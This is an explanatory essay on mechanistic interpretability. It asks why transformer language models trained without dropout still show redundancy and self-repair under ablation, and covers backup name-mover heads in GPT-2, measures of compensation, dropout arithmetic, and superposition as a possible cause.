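# Redundancy in language models trained without dropout, and superposition as a possible cause

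## What the question asks, and the background it needs

A language model has redundancy when it can lose one of its parts and still give nearly the same output, because other parts supply what the lost one would have. Researchers came across this in transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, while trying to work out what each part does. When they switched off a part that looked essential to a task, the model still did the task almost as well as before.

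Dropout is a training method that switches off random parts of a network at every step, which is an obvious reason for the network to develop backup components. Developers have mostly stopped using dropout for large language models. In *How to Think About Activation Patching*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda (2023) took it as clear that models trained with dropout learn backups. He wrote that models trained without it had not been studied very well on this point, but that "anecdotally redundancy still exists, though to a lesser degree". His "wild guess" was that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. These features interfere with one another, and the network might learn backup circuits to compensate for this interference.

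That passage, which also appears in his longer post *Attribution Patching*, makes a factual claim and guesses at a cause, but there was little evidence for either at the time. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Nanda guessed that the backups in GPT-2 exist to counteract dropout, and added only that they "allegedly" appear to some extent in GPT-Neo, an open model trained without it. Firmer evidence came within weeks, when McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) reported in *The Hydra Effect* that they had found compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without any dropout. This surprised them, because nobody removes a layer from a trained model in ordinary use, so using parameters to protect against this seems wasteful. They listed superposition as one possible explanation but didn't test it.

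The factual half of the question is also still open. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that apparent repair reflects an opposition between components that already exists in the intact model.

### How a transformer scores the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of about 50,000. At each position, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. Only the differences between logits affect the probabilities, so adding 5 to every logit would change nothing. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as likely, and one whose logit is 0.3 higher is about 1.35 times as likely. Many experiments therefore track the difference between the logit of the right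 answer and that of a plausible wrong one.

The model arrives at its logits by adding things up. Each position in the text has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a code for the token and its place in the text. Every layer reads the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In GPT-2 Small, the little OpenAI model on which researchers have done much of this work, the vector has 768 entries and passes through twelve blocks, each with an attention layer and an MLP layer (a plain two-step neural network). By the end, the vector is a sum:

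r = C₁ + C₂ + … + Cₙ

Each C is the output of one component, except the starting code, which is treated as a component for convenience. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds to the residual stream, whether a whole layer or a small part of one.

The small pieces are attention heads and MLP neurons. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It assigns a weight to each position up to the current one, mixes what is stored at those positions according to the weights, and adds the result to the current position. GPT-2 Small has twelve heads in each attention layer, 144 in all. An MLP neuron works within a single position. It computes a weighted sum of the residual stream, applies a function that maps negative values to roughly zero, and adds its own fixed vector, scaled by the result, back to the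 stream. Each MLP layer of GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons.

The residual stream is a sum of the components' outputs. To compute the logits, the model rescales this sum to a standard size and then multiplies it by a matrix. Each logit is therefore also a sum, and researchers can calculate how much each component contributed to it. The scaling factor depends on all the components together, so this breakdown is exact only if researchers hold that factor fixed.

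A circuit is a set of components that together carry out one identifiable computation. The term is fuzzy, as Nanda himself says. The standard example is indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Given the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the sentence, where a last group, the name movers, copies the unrepeated name into the output. The known circuit for this task has 26 heads.

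### Switching a component off

Ablating a component means replacing its output with something uninformative during a run of the model, then letting the run continue. It is not always obvious which replacements are uninformative.

Zero ablation replaces a component's output with a vector of zeros. This is simple but can be too disruptive. Suppose an activation always lies between 100 and 102, and the rest of the network relies on the 100 as a constant. Setting the activation to zero may severely disrupt the network, and the experimenter learns nothing about what the variation between 100 and 102 was for. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over many texts, which preserves the constant. But the average may be a value that never occurs. For example, if the outputs lie on a circle, their mean is the empty centre. Resample ablation substitutes the component's output on some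 other text, which is realistic but irrelevant to the current one. The results are noisy because they depend a lot on which text is chosen, so McGrath and colleagues used 15 alternative prompts for each measurement.

None of the three is neutral. As Rushing and Nanda point out, an ablated network may be in an internal state that no text could produce, and training did not optimize its behavior in such states. Some of what looks like compensation could therefore be accidental.

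Researchers can measure a component's contribution to a logit in two ways. The direct effect is what the component's own output adds to the logit, with all other components held fixed. The total effect is how much the logit changes when researchers ablate the component and let everything downstream recompute.

Rushing and Nanda give a small example. A head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token. If nothing else changed, ablating it would lower that logit by 0.5. In the actual run the logit drops by only 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is compensation, which they and most of the literature call self-repair:

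compensation = change in logit − change in direct effect = −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3

(This assumes that the pasted-in output has a direct effect of about zero, which is usually close to the truth.)

Naively, the total effect of ablating a head should be larger than its direct effect, because ablation removes both the head's own contribution and the input that later components take from it. For example, the heads that detect the second "John" matter because other heads use their output, even if they add almost nothing to the logit of "Mary" themselves. So when the total effect is smaller than the direct effect, later components must have changed their contributions in the opposite direction.

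The subtraction doesn't show what changed, though. A later head may have taken over the missing head's function, a component that had been suppressing the answer may now suppress it less, or the rescaling step may have amplified everything that was left. Each of these would give the same 0.3. Compensation also leaves out part of what Nanda means by redundancy, which includes both serial redundancy, where a later component takes over after a failure, and parallel redundancy, where several components supply the same thing all along.

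### Dropout

Dropout sets randomly chosen activations or attention weights to zero at each training step, which amounts to making small zero ablations throughout training. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives a dropout rate of 10% for GPT-2 and its contemporaries BERT and T5. Dropout was meant to prevent overfitting, but large models trained on a single pass through their data hardly overfit, so their developers omit it.

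### Features that share a neuron

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is Python code" or "this text is a Bible verse". Researchers usually assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and that the model represents the feature by shifting its activations some distance along that direction. Neurons in language models seldom follow the simplest arrangement, in which each neuron represents one feature. Many respond to several unrelated things.

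*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explains this by proposing that networks represent more features than they have neurons or, more generally, dimensions. An n-dimensional space has room for only n directions at right angles to each other, but for many more that are almost at right angles. Networks are under pressure to use these extra directions because they have so many features to represent. The residual stream of GPT-2 Small, for example, has 768 dimensions for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, plus any features beyond the tokens themselves.

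In a toy example with four neurons, each feature switches on a pair of them. Four neurons make six different pairs, so they can represent six features instead of the four they could represent with one neuron each. Suppose Python code switches on neurons 1 and 2, and a Bible verse switches on neurons 1 and 3. A later component that reads only neuron 1 cannot tell the two features apart. If it averages neurons 1 and 2 instead, it gets 1 on Python code and 0.5 on a Bible verse, even though the verse contains no Python.

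That stray 0.5 is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other active features that overlap with it. On its own it does little harm, because a neuron with a suitable threshold can filter out a signal as low as 0.5. But if a third feature, "this is a news headline", uses neurons 2 and 4, then a headline that quotes a Bible verse turns on both neurons 1 and 2. Their average is 1, so the later component gets the same signal it would get from Python code, and no threshold can separate the two cases.

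Superposition does little harm because most features are rare. If two features each occur independently 1% of the time, at least one is present about 2% of the time, but both are present only 0.01% of the time. The network can therefore use both features nearly always without interference between them. Nanda's guess is about whether the interference when both are present does enough harm to justify a backup.

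Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks can store more features than they have dimensions, at the expense of interference between the features. They trained a network to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important features when all five were always present, but stored extra ones when the features were rare. The networks were tiny and the data synthetic, and the researchers said it was very unclear how far the results carry over to real models.

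### Why it matters

Ablation is one of the main ways researchers judge what a component does. They remove the component and take a drop in performance as evidence that it mattered, and no change as evidence that it didn't. Redundancy makes the second inference unreliable, because other components can do the job of the one removed.

Ablation can greatly understate a head's importance, as the name movers show. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main name movers from GPT-2 Small. This reduced the model's margin for the correct name over the competing one by only 0.28 logits, about 11% of the original 2.57. These three heads write the answer into the output, but removing them has little effect because eight backup heads make up most of the loss. Ablation also understates the backups' importance, since removing one while the main heads still work changes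 little. When Gong and colleagues removed both groups together, the damage was 1.9 times the sum of the individual effects. They also proved that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless component on any score computed from its behaviour in the intact model, so finding it requires disrupting something else first. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, so these figures show how large the distortion can get, but not how large it is in a model trained without dropout.

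Compensation may not be a serious problem for interpretability. Rushing and Nanda note that tracing a circuit only requires deciding whether a component belongs in it, and that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partly underestimating a component's importance often won't change the decision. The decision is less reliable for borderline components and for narrow tasks where compensation happens to be nearly complete. McGrath and colleagues had run into the effect while trying to automate ablation studies. They worried that a program that picks its next target by total effect is using a measure that doesn't fully reflect how the intact network computes its answer.

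The cause of backups affects how far researchers can trust single ablations. If backups came from dropout alone, researchers could treat them as a quirk of GPT-2 and its contemporaries and trust single ablations more in current models. If superposition produces them, they should appear in any model that packs its features tightly, with or without dropout.

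## Kinds of redundancy and how to tell them apart

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the difference between parallel and serial redundancy with a standard example from the philosophy of causation, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If both rocks hit at the same moment, and either would have broken the bottle alone, the redundancy is parallel. If Suzy's rock hits first, but Billy's would have broken the bottle had she missed, the redundancy is serial, also called backup. Suppression release needs a different example. Suppose Billy holds a cushion in front of the bottle instead of throwing a rock. The cushion reduces the damage Suzy's rock does, so preventing her throw makes less difference than its force would suggest.

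Suppose component A adds to the logit of the right answer on a given text. Let b be the amount another component, B, adds to that logit in the intact model, and b′ the amount B adds with A removed.

- **Parallel redundancy:** b is positive and b′ = b. B supplies the same thing as A all along and doesn't respond to A's loss.
- **Serial redundancy (backup):** b is about zero and b′ is positive. B comes after A and takes over when A fails.
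- **Suppression release:** b is negative and b′ is closer to zero. B comes after A and was cancelling part of A's signal.

Real components can mix these. A head that goes from −0.3 to +0.4 has released 0.3 of suppression and supplied 0.4 of backup.

A model can tolerate damage without being redundant. It tolerates the loss of a component if some measure of its performance stays about the same, but the component may have contributed nothing on that text, or the measure may be too coarse. Accuracy only measures whether the right answer ranks first, so that answer can lose much of its lead with no change in accuracy. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn against such measures for exploratory work. They prefer the difference between two logits because even probabilities can distort the size of an effect. The same 2-logit gain can raise a probability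 by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Mueller cites developers' ability to prune models without much loss as evidence that redundancy is common, but this is weak evidence for any of the three kinds, since the pruned parts may have been unused.

### What the compensation formula leaves open

Compensation is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. In Rushing and Nanda's example, the head contributed 0.5 but the logit fell by only 0.2, so compensation was 0.3. If the logit had fallen by 0.5, compensation would have been zero. A fall of 0.8 would have given −0.3, which they regard as breakage further down the network. A rise of 0.1 would have given 0.6, which is more than the head contributed. Such overcorrection does occur on individual tokens.

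A toy model from McGrath and colleagues makes it clear how little a positive value settles. They write the output of a small network as

y = x + f(x, u)

where u is the input, x is an early component that copies the input (so x = u in the intact network), and f is a later component with access to both. They then ask which f would keep y the same when an experimenter sets x to zero. Two simple forms do:

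- Erasure: f(x, u) = −x
- Self-repair: f(x, u) = 0 if x = u, and u otherwise

When u = 1, the output with erasure is 1 − 1 = 0 before the ablation and 0 + 0 = 0 after it. With self-repair, it is 1 + 0 = 1 before and 0 + 1 = 1 after. In both networks, the direct effect of x falls by 1 and the output doesn't change, so compensation is 1 and doesn't distinguish the network that always passes its input on from the one that never does.

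Repair, the form that is a real backup, also requires more of f than erasure does. To erase, f only has to read x and write its negative. To repair, f has to produce u when x is gone, so it needs its own route to the input and a way to detect that x has failed.

Erasure is usually partial. In Rushing and Nanda's version, an upstream component adds x to a logit and a downstream one responds by adding −0.7x, for a net effect of 0.3x. If ablating the upstream component also removes the downstream response, the logit falls by 0.3x instead of x, and compensation is 0.7x. This requires the upstream component to cause the downstream response. If a third component further upstream drives both, ablating the one that adds x leaves the −0.7x in place, the logit falls by the full x, and compensation is zero. Rushing and Nanda do not count this as erasure.

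Compensation can appear even when no other component changes its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the residual stream, so the final rescaling amplifies what remains. Suppose a head in the last layer has only the final rescaling after it, its direct effect is 0.5, and the correct-token logit is 10. If the ablation makes the rescaling 2% stronger, the logit changes by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31, and the measured compensation is 0.5 − 0.31 = 0.19.

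The formula can also miss redundancy that is there. If parallel copies write directly to the logits, it gives a compensation of zero, because removing one copy doesn't change the other's output. It also gives about zero for a head that only passes information to later heads and has a backup that fully replaces it, because the head's direct effect was already about zero and removing it doesn't change the logit.

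### One example, four experiments

Suppose three attention heads contribute to the margin, which is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit among the other answers. Head A adds 1, and head C always adds 2. Head B comes after A, and its effect differs across three versions of the model. In the parallel version, B always adds 1. In the backup version, B adds nothing when A is intact and 0.7 when A is removed. In the suppression version, B subtracts 0.7 when A is intact and has no effect when A is removed.

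| Effect on the margin | Parallel | Backup | Suppression release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact margin | 4.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Remove A | −1.0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Remove B | −1.0 | 0 | +0.7 |
| Remove A and B | −2.0 | −1.0 | −0.3 |
| Remove A, hold B at its intact output | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The margin stays positive in every experiment, so someone who recorded only accuracy would find no difference anywhere.

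Removing A alone cannot distinguish backup from suppression release, because the margin falls by 0.3 and compensation is 0.7 in both. Freezing B at its output from the intact model while A is removed doesn't distinguish them either. The margin then falls by the full 1.0 in both cases, which shows that B was responsible for the compensation but not whether it was contributing more or suppressing less. Freezing B does identify parallel copies, because in that case it doesn't change how far the margin falls.

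Ablating A and B together distinguishes backup from suppression release. With backup, the joint loss is the full 1.0. With suppression release, it is only 0.3, the same as from ablating A alone, because B stops doing anything once A is gone. The joint loss has to be compared with the loss from ablating A alone. Comparing it with the sum of the two single losses gives the same excess in both cases: 1.0 − (0.3 + 0) = 0.7 for backup and 0.3 − (0.3 − 0.7) = 0.7 for suppression release.

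Gong and colleagues built their search method on a comparison that does work. For each candidate head, they measure the size of its ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank heads by how much the effect grows. In the example, B's effect grows from 0 to 0.7 if it is a backup, shrinks from 0.7 to 0 if it is a suppressor, and stays at 1 if it is a parallel copy. In GPT-2 Small, a documented backup name mover ranked above a randomly chosen head of another kind 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that used only the intact model. The method depends on removing the right heads first. When the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads whose loss did similar damage, the method's 94% fell to about 40%, no better than guessing.

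In a real model, dozens of later components shift at once and someone has to do the bookkeeping. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, use an exact identity:

harm to the output = contribution removed − suppression released − backup response − effect of rescaling

In the 12-billion-parameter model of Pythia, a family of open language models, the removed heads had contributed 0.85 logits on sentences of the "Mary and John" type. Release restored 0.08 logits, the backup response 0.14 and rescaling 0.05, leaving a net drop of 0.58.

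The labels in this identity are less precise than its arithmetic. "Suppression released" covers only the two heads per model that Gupta and colleagues had identified as suppressors. "Backup response" is the net change in everything else, including all MLP layers, so an MLP neuron that stops cancelling a signal counts as backup. Because the response is a net sum, it can be small even when individual heads respond strongly. The attention heads in that sum had a net change of only 0.07, but freezing the 34 heads that had responded most helpfully in an earlier set of sentences increased harm by about 0.30. The researchers suggest that opposing responses may cancel in the sum, but they have not tested this.

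Another approach is to cut a single connection. In path patching, as Heimersheim and Nanda describe it, the experimenter changes A's output only as B receives it, while every other component still receives the original. If B is a suppressor that reads A directly, it suppresses less even though A's own contribution still reaches the output. Gupta and colleagues tried this across the Pythia models, and the suppressors did suppress less. The heads that had compensated after a full ablation hardly changed, so they probably respond to some wider change in the computation.

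*Every Ablation Is a Dose* objects to any all-or-nothing removal, because deleting a component gives only one data point, which cannot show whether a later component switches on at a threshold or responds in proportion to the change. It proposes reducing the signal in steps and plotting the response. In the example, with A at half strength, the suppressor would subtract 0.35, while a switch-like backup might still add nothing.

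This is a good test for switches, but the slope doesn't distinguish backup from suppression. Let a be the strength of A, from 1 (intact) to 0 (gone). The suppressor contributes −0.7a, and a backup that responds in proportion contributes 0.7 − 0.7a. Both have a slope of −0.7, but in the intact model the suppressor opposes the answer while the backup contributes nothing. The paper defines any component with a negative slope as a "counterweight", so a proportional backup would get that label too. To conclude that apparent repair is the release of existing opposition, one also needs to know that the component opposed the answer when A was intact.

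The results of all these experiments depend on what the experimenter substitutes for the missing output. Nanda notes that a replacement taken from another text might preserve whatever signal marks the earlier head as undamaged, in which case the backup heads would not compensate for it. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026), which tests every subset of small neuron groups in three families of models, reports that zero ablation and resampling disagreed completely about the same neurons.

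### OR, AND and plain addition

Interpretability researchers often describe redundancy with logic gates. If a later component becomes active whenever at least one of two earlier components does, the earlier pair forms an OR, and removing one of the pair changes nothing. If the later component becomes active only when both do, the pair forms an AND, which has no redundancy because removing either input deactivates the later component.

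Besides removing an activation, an experimenter can paste a working one into a run that lacks it. For example, the clean text might be "The Colosseum is in" and the corrupted text "The Louvre is in". Copying an activation from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) tests whether the clean activation was necessary for the answer "Rome". Copying from clean to corrupted (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda work out the results for OR and AND gates. With an OR gate, noising one input does nothing, while denoising one input restores the behaviour. With an AND gate, noising either input breaks the behaviour, and denoising only one does nothing.

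*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds a third gate, the ADDER, where each input contributes its own share and both kinds of patching find it. This suggests sorting inputs by searching for the circuit twice, once by noising and once by denoising. Inputs found only by denoising belong to ORs, those found only by noising belong to ANDs, and those found by both belong to ADDERs. The two searches need equally strict thresholds, or some ADDER inputs will be misclassified. Most circuit-finding methods rely on noising, so they tend to miss parts of every OR.

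Parallel redundancy can take the form of an OR or an ADDER, and only an OR hides the loss of a copy. Two heads that each write +1 to the margin, as in the parallel version above, form an ADDER, so removing one lowers the margin by 1. For the loss to go unnoticed, something downstream has to saturate, so that the second copy adds little once the first is present. Mueller thinks that shared effects in neural networks are generally additive, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated the truly redundant kind in a large language model. If it exists, the compensation formula won't detect it. The inputs of an OR act through their receiver and may have no direct effect on the logits, so removing one changes neither quantity in the formula, just as removing a completely useless component would.

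Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as ORs too, and Chen and colleagues report that the ORs they find typically connect backup paths for the same function. A fully dormant backup fits this comparison only partly. Noising it has no effect, as with one input to an OR, but pasting its clean activation into the corrupted run restores nothing. The main head performed the function in the clean run, so the backup's clean activation contains nothing useful. The experimenter therefore has to disable the main head to detect the backup.

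### Two hard cases

Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name mover heads of GPT-2 Small sometimes move names in general text even when the model is intact, although on the "Mary and John" sentences these heads seem to act only as replacements. Rushing and Nanda also gave the backups the residual stream that the main name movers read, and the backups then began to move names as well.

The definitions can handle this because they apply to one text at a time. The same head can be a backup on one sentence and the main head for the task on another. "Backup head" is therefore not a permanent type of head, which changes what needs explaining. A head's usefulness on other texts justifies the parameters it uses. We still need to explain why it has little effect when another head has already acted, but performs the task when that head is missing.

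It also means that averages can mislead. Suppose A moves names on half of all texts and B on the other half, adding 1 each time. Averaged over all texts, each adds 0.5 in the intact model, as two parallel copies would. Testing on a narrow set of texts can also make components look redundant when they aren't. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a component that predicts country names. On some narrow range of questions, the two neurons would look interchangeable, although they respond to different things.

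A feature spread over two neurons is harder to classify. In the toy network described earlier, Python code activates neurons 1 and 2, a Bible verse activates neurons 1 and 3, and a later component detects Python by averaging neurons 1 and 2. On text that contains only Python, the average is 1, and removing neuron 2 lowers it to 0.5. Whether the two neurons are redundant depends on the later component's threshold. If the threshold is below 0.5, either neuron is enough and the pair forms an OR, but a Bible verse also gives 0.5 and triggers the detector. If the threshold is above 0.5, Bible verses don't trigger the detector, but Python doesn't either when one of the neurons is removed, so the pair forms an AND. The second neuron can therefore serve as a spare or help distinguish Python from Bible verses, but it can't do both in this detector.

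An experimenter may not notice this, because most features are rare and the texts in an experiment probably contain none of the competing ones. Nanda expects that each neuron will then seem able to recover some of the performance on its own, and that researchers will see many apparently redundant components doing similar things.

He also remarks that parallel redundancy can be thought of as just superposition. If two neurons both represent a feature, one can treat their combination as the single "effective" neuron for it. The two copies then become one feature whose direction runs across two neurons. This works when the neurons also carry other features. If they represent only that one feature, the network is using more neurons than it has features, which is the opposite of superposition.

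Where the redescription works, it makes part of Nanda's guess true by definition. Superposition and this sort of parallel redundancy are then the same arrangement under different names, so superposition can't cause the redundancy, and finding many neurons that share a feature would not be evidence for the guess. Evidence could still confirm or refute the guess about serial redundancy, because treating two neurons as one doesn't explain why a component should stay inactive until another fails.

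## Why dropout was expected to produce redundancy

The dropout explanation comes from the experiment that first uncovered backup heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small predicts "Mary" in the "Mary and John" sentences. They generated test sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, and measured the margin, which is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the repeated name (John). The margin averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the repeated one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

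The circuit they found ends in three name movers, the heads that copy the unrepeated name into the output. Four earlier heads reduce the name movers' attention to John, and the name movers attend to Mary with an average weight of 0.59. To check that the name movers copy names, the researchers calculated what each would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's five highest-ranked tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, the negative name movers, lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads hedge the prediction, which would reduce the loss from confident mistakes.

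### The heads that took over

Most jobs in this circuit have several heads doing them, so Wang and colleagues wanted to be sure that they had not missed any name movers. They ablated all three at once, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences that contained three unrelated names. This preserves the grammar of the sentence but removes the identity of the answer. To their surprise, the margin fell by only 5%, or about 0.18 logits. (Gong and colleagues' figure of 11% for the same three heads comes from a test in which the intact margin was 2.57.)

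With the name movers gone, the researchers searched again for heads that write directly to the logits, and found that others had taken over. They kept eight that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2%, a choice they call arbitrary, and named them backup name movers. In the intact model, these eight heads do not all do the same thing:

- Four attend to Mary and copy her name, much as the name movers do.
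- Two attend equally to Mary and John and copy both names.
- One attends more to the first "John" and favours John.
- One attends to the second "John". The main text describes it as copying that name, while the appendix describes it as writing against it, which would help Mary.

At least two of the eight backup heads cannot be serial backups. Heads in the same layer are computed at the same time, so a head can be affected only by heads in earlier layers. Counting from zero, two of the name movers are in layer 9 and the third is in layer 10. Two of the backups are also in layer 9, so removing the name movers cannot change the output of those two. Anything they contribute is therefore parallel redundancy, as defined earlier. They contributed the same amount before the knockout, so they cannot explain why the margin fell so little.

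Suppression release accounts for some of the recovery. After the knockout, both negative name movers pushed against the answer less, and one of them began pushing toward it. Wang and colleagues did not measure this effect separately from the new copying by the later backups. Their list of 26 heads, which includes the backups, is also incomplete. They searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently, and found sets that left the two margins up to 3.09 logits apart.

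They hypothesized that dropout had caused the compensation, because a model trained with it would have been "optimized for robustness to dysfunctional parts". They said more work was needed to find the origin of the effect and to see whether it occurred beyond this one case.

### How dropout rewards spare copies

The conjecture is plausible because dropout adds noise, and spreading a contribution over several components reduces that noise. Suppose the model should add c logits to the margin, and n carriers (heads, neurons or anything else that dropout can remove) each supply an equal share, c/n. At each training step, dropout removes each carrier with probability p, independently of the others, and multiplies the survivors by 1/(1 − p) so that the average total stays at c. A single carrier then supplies (c/n)/(1 − p) with probability 1 − p, and nothing otherwise. The variance of its share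 is (c/n)² × p/(1 − p). Variances of independent quantities add, so the variance of the total is n times this:

variance = p c² / ((1 − p) n)

With p = 0.1 and c = 3 logits, the variance is 1.0 for one carrier and 0.25 for four. A single carrier contributes 3.33 logits on 90% of steps and nothing on the other 10%. With four carriers, the whole contribution disappears on only one step in 10,000.

This noise makes the model's predictions worse on average. The training loss is minus the logarithm of the probability of the right token. If Mary and John were the only candidates, the loss at a margin of m would be ln(1 + e^(−m)), which is 0.049 at a margin of 3. Raising the margin to 3.33 lowers the loss only to 0.035, but dropping it to zero raises the loss to 0.693. The occasional failures therefore cost much more than the slightly larger margins gain. For a contribution of 3 logits with 10%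 dropout, the averages are:

| Carriers | Variance | Chance that all fail | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 10% | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1% | 0.066 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.01% | 0.056 |

Adding a second carrier brings most of the benefit. Without dropout, p is zero, so the variance is zero for any number of carriers and the loss is 0.049 in every row. Spreading a contribution over more carriers therefore doesn't lower the loss in this way when a model is trained without dropout.

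This argument predicts parallel redundancy, in which the carriers' effects add up and nothing compensates for a carrier that is removed. Removing one of four carriers from the trained model would lower the margin by 0.75 logits, and removing all four would lower it by 3. But when Wang and colleagues removed all the known carriers, the margin hardly moved.

A separate argument suggests that dropout favors serial backup, in which a later component supplies a main component's full contribution only when the main one is missing. Suppose dropout removes each component independently with probability 0.1. The main component survives on 90% of steps and the backup replaces it on another 9%, so the full contribution arrives on 99% of steps. Two parallel components that each supply half would deliver the full contribution on only 81% of steps, and half of it on 18%. A backup therefore gives steadier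 results with the same number of components.

Training should also favour backups that stay inactive while the main component works, because it rewards probabilities that match how often each token comes next. GPT-2 Small gives the right name a probability of only 49% on average, since other words could follow "gave a drink to". If the backup added its 3 logits to the main component's 3, the model would be overconfident.

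The model can learn such a response only if the main component sometimes fails during training. Dropout causes these failures regularly, and each time, gradient descent adjusts the model's parameters so that a replacement would compensate better. Without dropout, the failures need another cause. Nanda guesses that superposition may be one, since interference could corrupt the main component's output on ordinary text.

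### What dropout removes from a transformer

The usual kind of dropout doesn't remove whole components, although both arguments assume it does. *Attention mechanisms in neural networks* (2026) lists the three places where transformers apply dropout: the input embeddings (the vectors that initially represent the tokens), the output of each layer before the model adds it to the residual stream, and the attention weights.

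Dropout on a layer's output, often called residual dropout, zeroes individual entries of a vector. In GPT-2 Small that vector has 768 entries, so a rate of 10% zeroes about 77 of them at each position. A head's contribution to a logit is a sum over all 768 entries, so the entries are the carriers here. If a head's 3 logits came equally from all of them, the formula would give a variance of 1/768, or a typical fluctuation of 0.04 logits. The fluctuation would be larger if the entries contributed unevenly or partly cancelled, but the head's contribution would seldom fall close to zero.

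A second head in the same layer might not reduce the noise from residual dropout. This dropout acts after the layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so all of them lose the same entries. If two heads write the same vector, splitting a contribution between them doesn't change the noise. Only a copy in another layer, where dropout picks different entries, would reduce it.

Attention dropout fits the argument much better. It zeroes individual attention weights, each of which sets how much a head takes from one position. A name mover gets Mary's name from a single position, so if dropout zeroes that weight, the head fails at this task, although it still passes on information from other positions. Each head has its own attention weights, so failures in different heads are independent, as the calculation requires. A head that gathers information from many positions loses only a little when one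 weight is zeroed. The case for dropout as the cause of backup heads therefore depends mostly on attention dropout, and on heads that read from one position.

Even then, training rarely produces the situation that Wang and colleagues created, in which all three name movers are removed. With a 10% dropout rate, exactly one of the three loses its link to Mary on 24% of the steps where such a sentence occurs, two on 2.7%, and all three on only 0.1%. The backups would therefore have been trained mostly to replace a single name mover. That could be enough if they respond in proportion to how much of the signal is missing. Otherwise, dropout is a weaker explanation of the 5% figure than it first appears.

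*On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) reports a limit of this kind in networks that were not language models. Dropout made them robust to the removal of units up to the fraction removed in training, but beyond that fraction they still depended heavily on single directions. That limit is hard to apply to GPT-2 Small, because removing three of its 144 heads removes only 2% of them but can remove all of its main name movers.

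Some training methods do remove whole components. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) describes one that switches off entire attention heads at random and rescales the rest, so each layer has to work with a different subset of heads at every step. Other methods skip whole layers. Both kinds closely match the calculation's assumptions, so a model trained with one of them would be a better place than GPT-2 to look for backups caused by dropout.

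Image networks offer some evidence on whether removing larger units during training produces redundancy. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) reports an experiment that applied dropout to one layer of an image classifier, switching off half of that layer's channels at each training step. Ablating any single channel in the layer then did much less harm to the worst-affected class than it did without dropout, because the information about each class was spread over many channels. But ablating units in the layer below did more harm, so dropout had made that layer less redundant.

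The effect also varies with the type of network. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) finds that dropout made the components of VGG-13, a plain stack of layers, more redundant. It had little effect on ResNet-34 and ResNet-50, whose layers add their outputs to a running total, as a transformer's do. *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations* (2023) studies a different kind of redundancy, in which a random subset of a layer's neurons does nearly as well as the whole layer. Its tests included ResNet-50 models with dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.8, and it concludes that this redundancy is probably a natural property of what deep networks learn. None of these experiments measured whether later components respond when an earlier one is lost, so they are more relevant to parallel redundancy than to backup.

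### Which models had dropout

Much of the argument depends on GPT-2 having been trained with dropout, and the evidence for this is mostly indirect. Liu and colleagues give a rate of 0.1. Hugging Face's *GPT-2*, a documentation page for its software library, lists default rates of 0.1 for embeddings, attention weights and layer outputs, but these are the library's settings, not OpenAI's record of how it trained the model. In *Why do OpenAI's GPT-2 weights beat mine?*, the blogger Giles reports a rate of zero in the settings files that came with his copy of the weights. That zero may not reflect the training rate, because dropout is turned off when a finished model runs. OpenAI most likely used a rate of 0.1 in training.

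Hugging Face's *GPT-Neo* page lists default dropout rates of zero in all three places. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that made the Pythia models, has published separate versions of the 160-million-parameter model named *pythia-160m-alldropout* and *pythia-160m-attndropout*. This naming implies that the standard versions had no dropout.

| Model | Dropout in pretraining | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
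| GPT-2 | 0.1, very probably | Liu and colleagues; library defaults from Hugging Face |
| GPT-Neo | None | Library defaults from Hugging Face |
| Pythia, standard versions | Apparently none | Separate dropout versions from EleutherAI |
| Llama | None reported | Liu and colleagues |
| Chinchilla-type model, 7 billion parameters | None | McGrath and colleagues |

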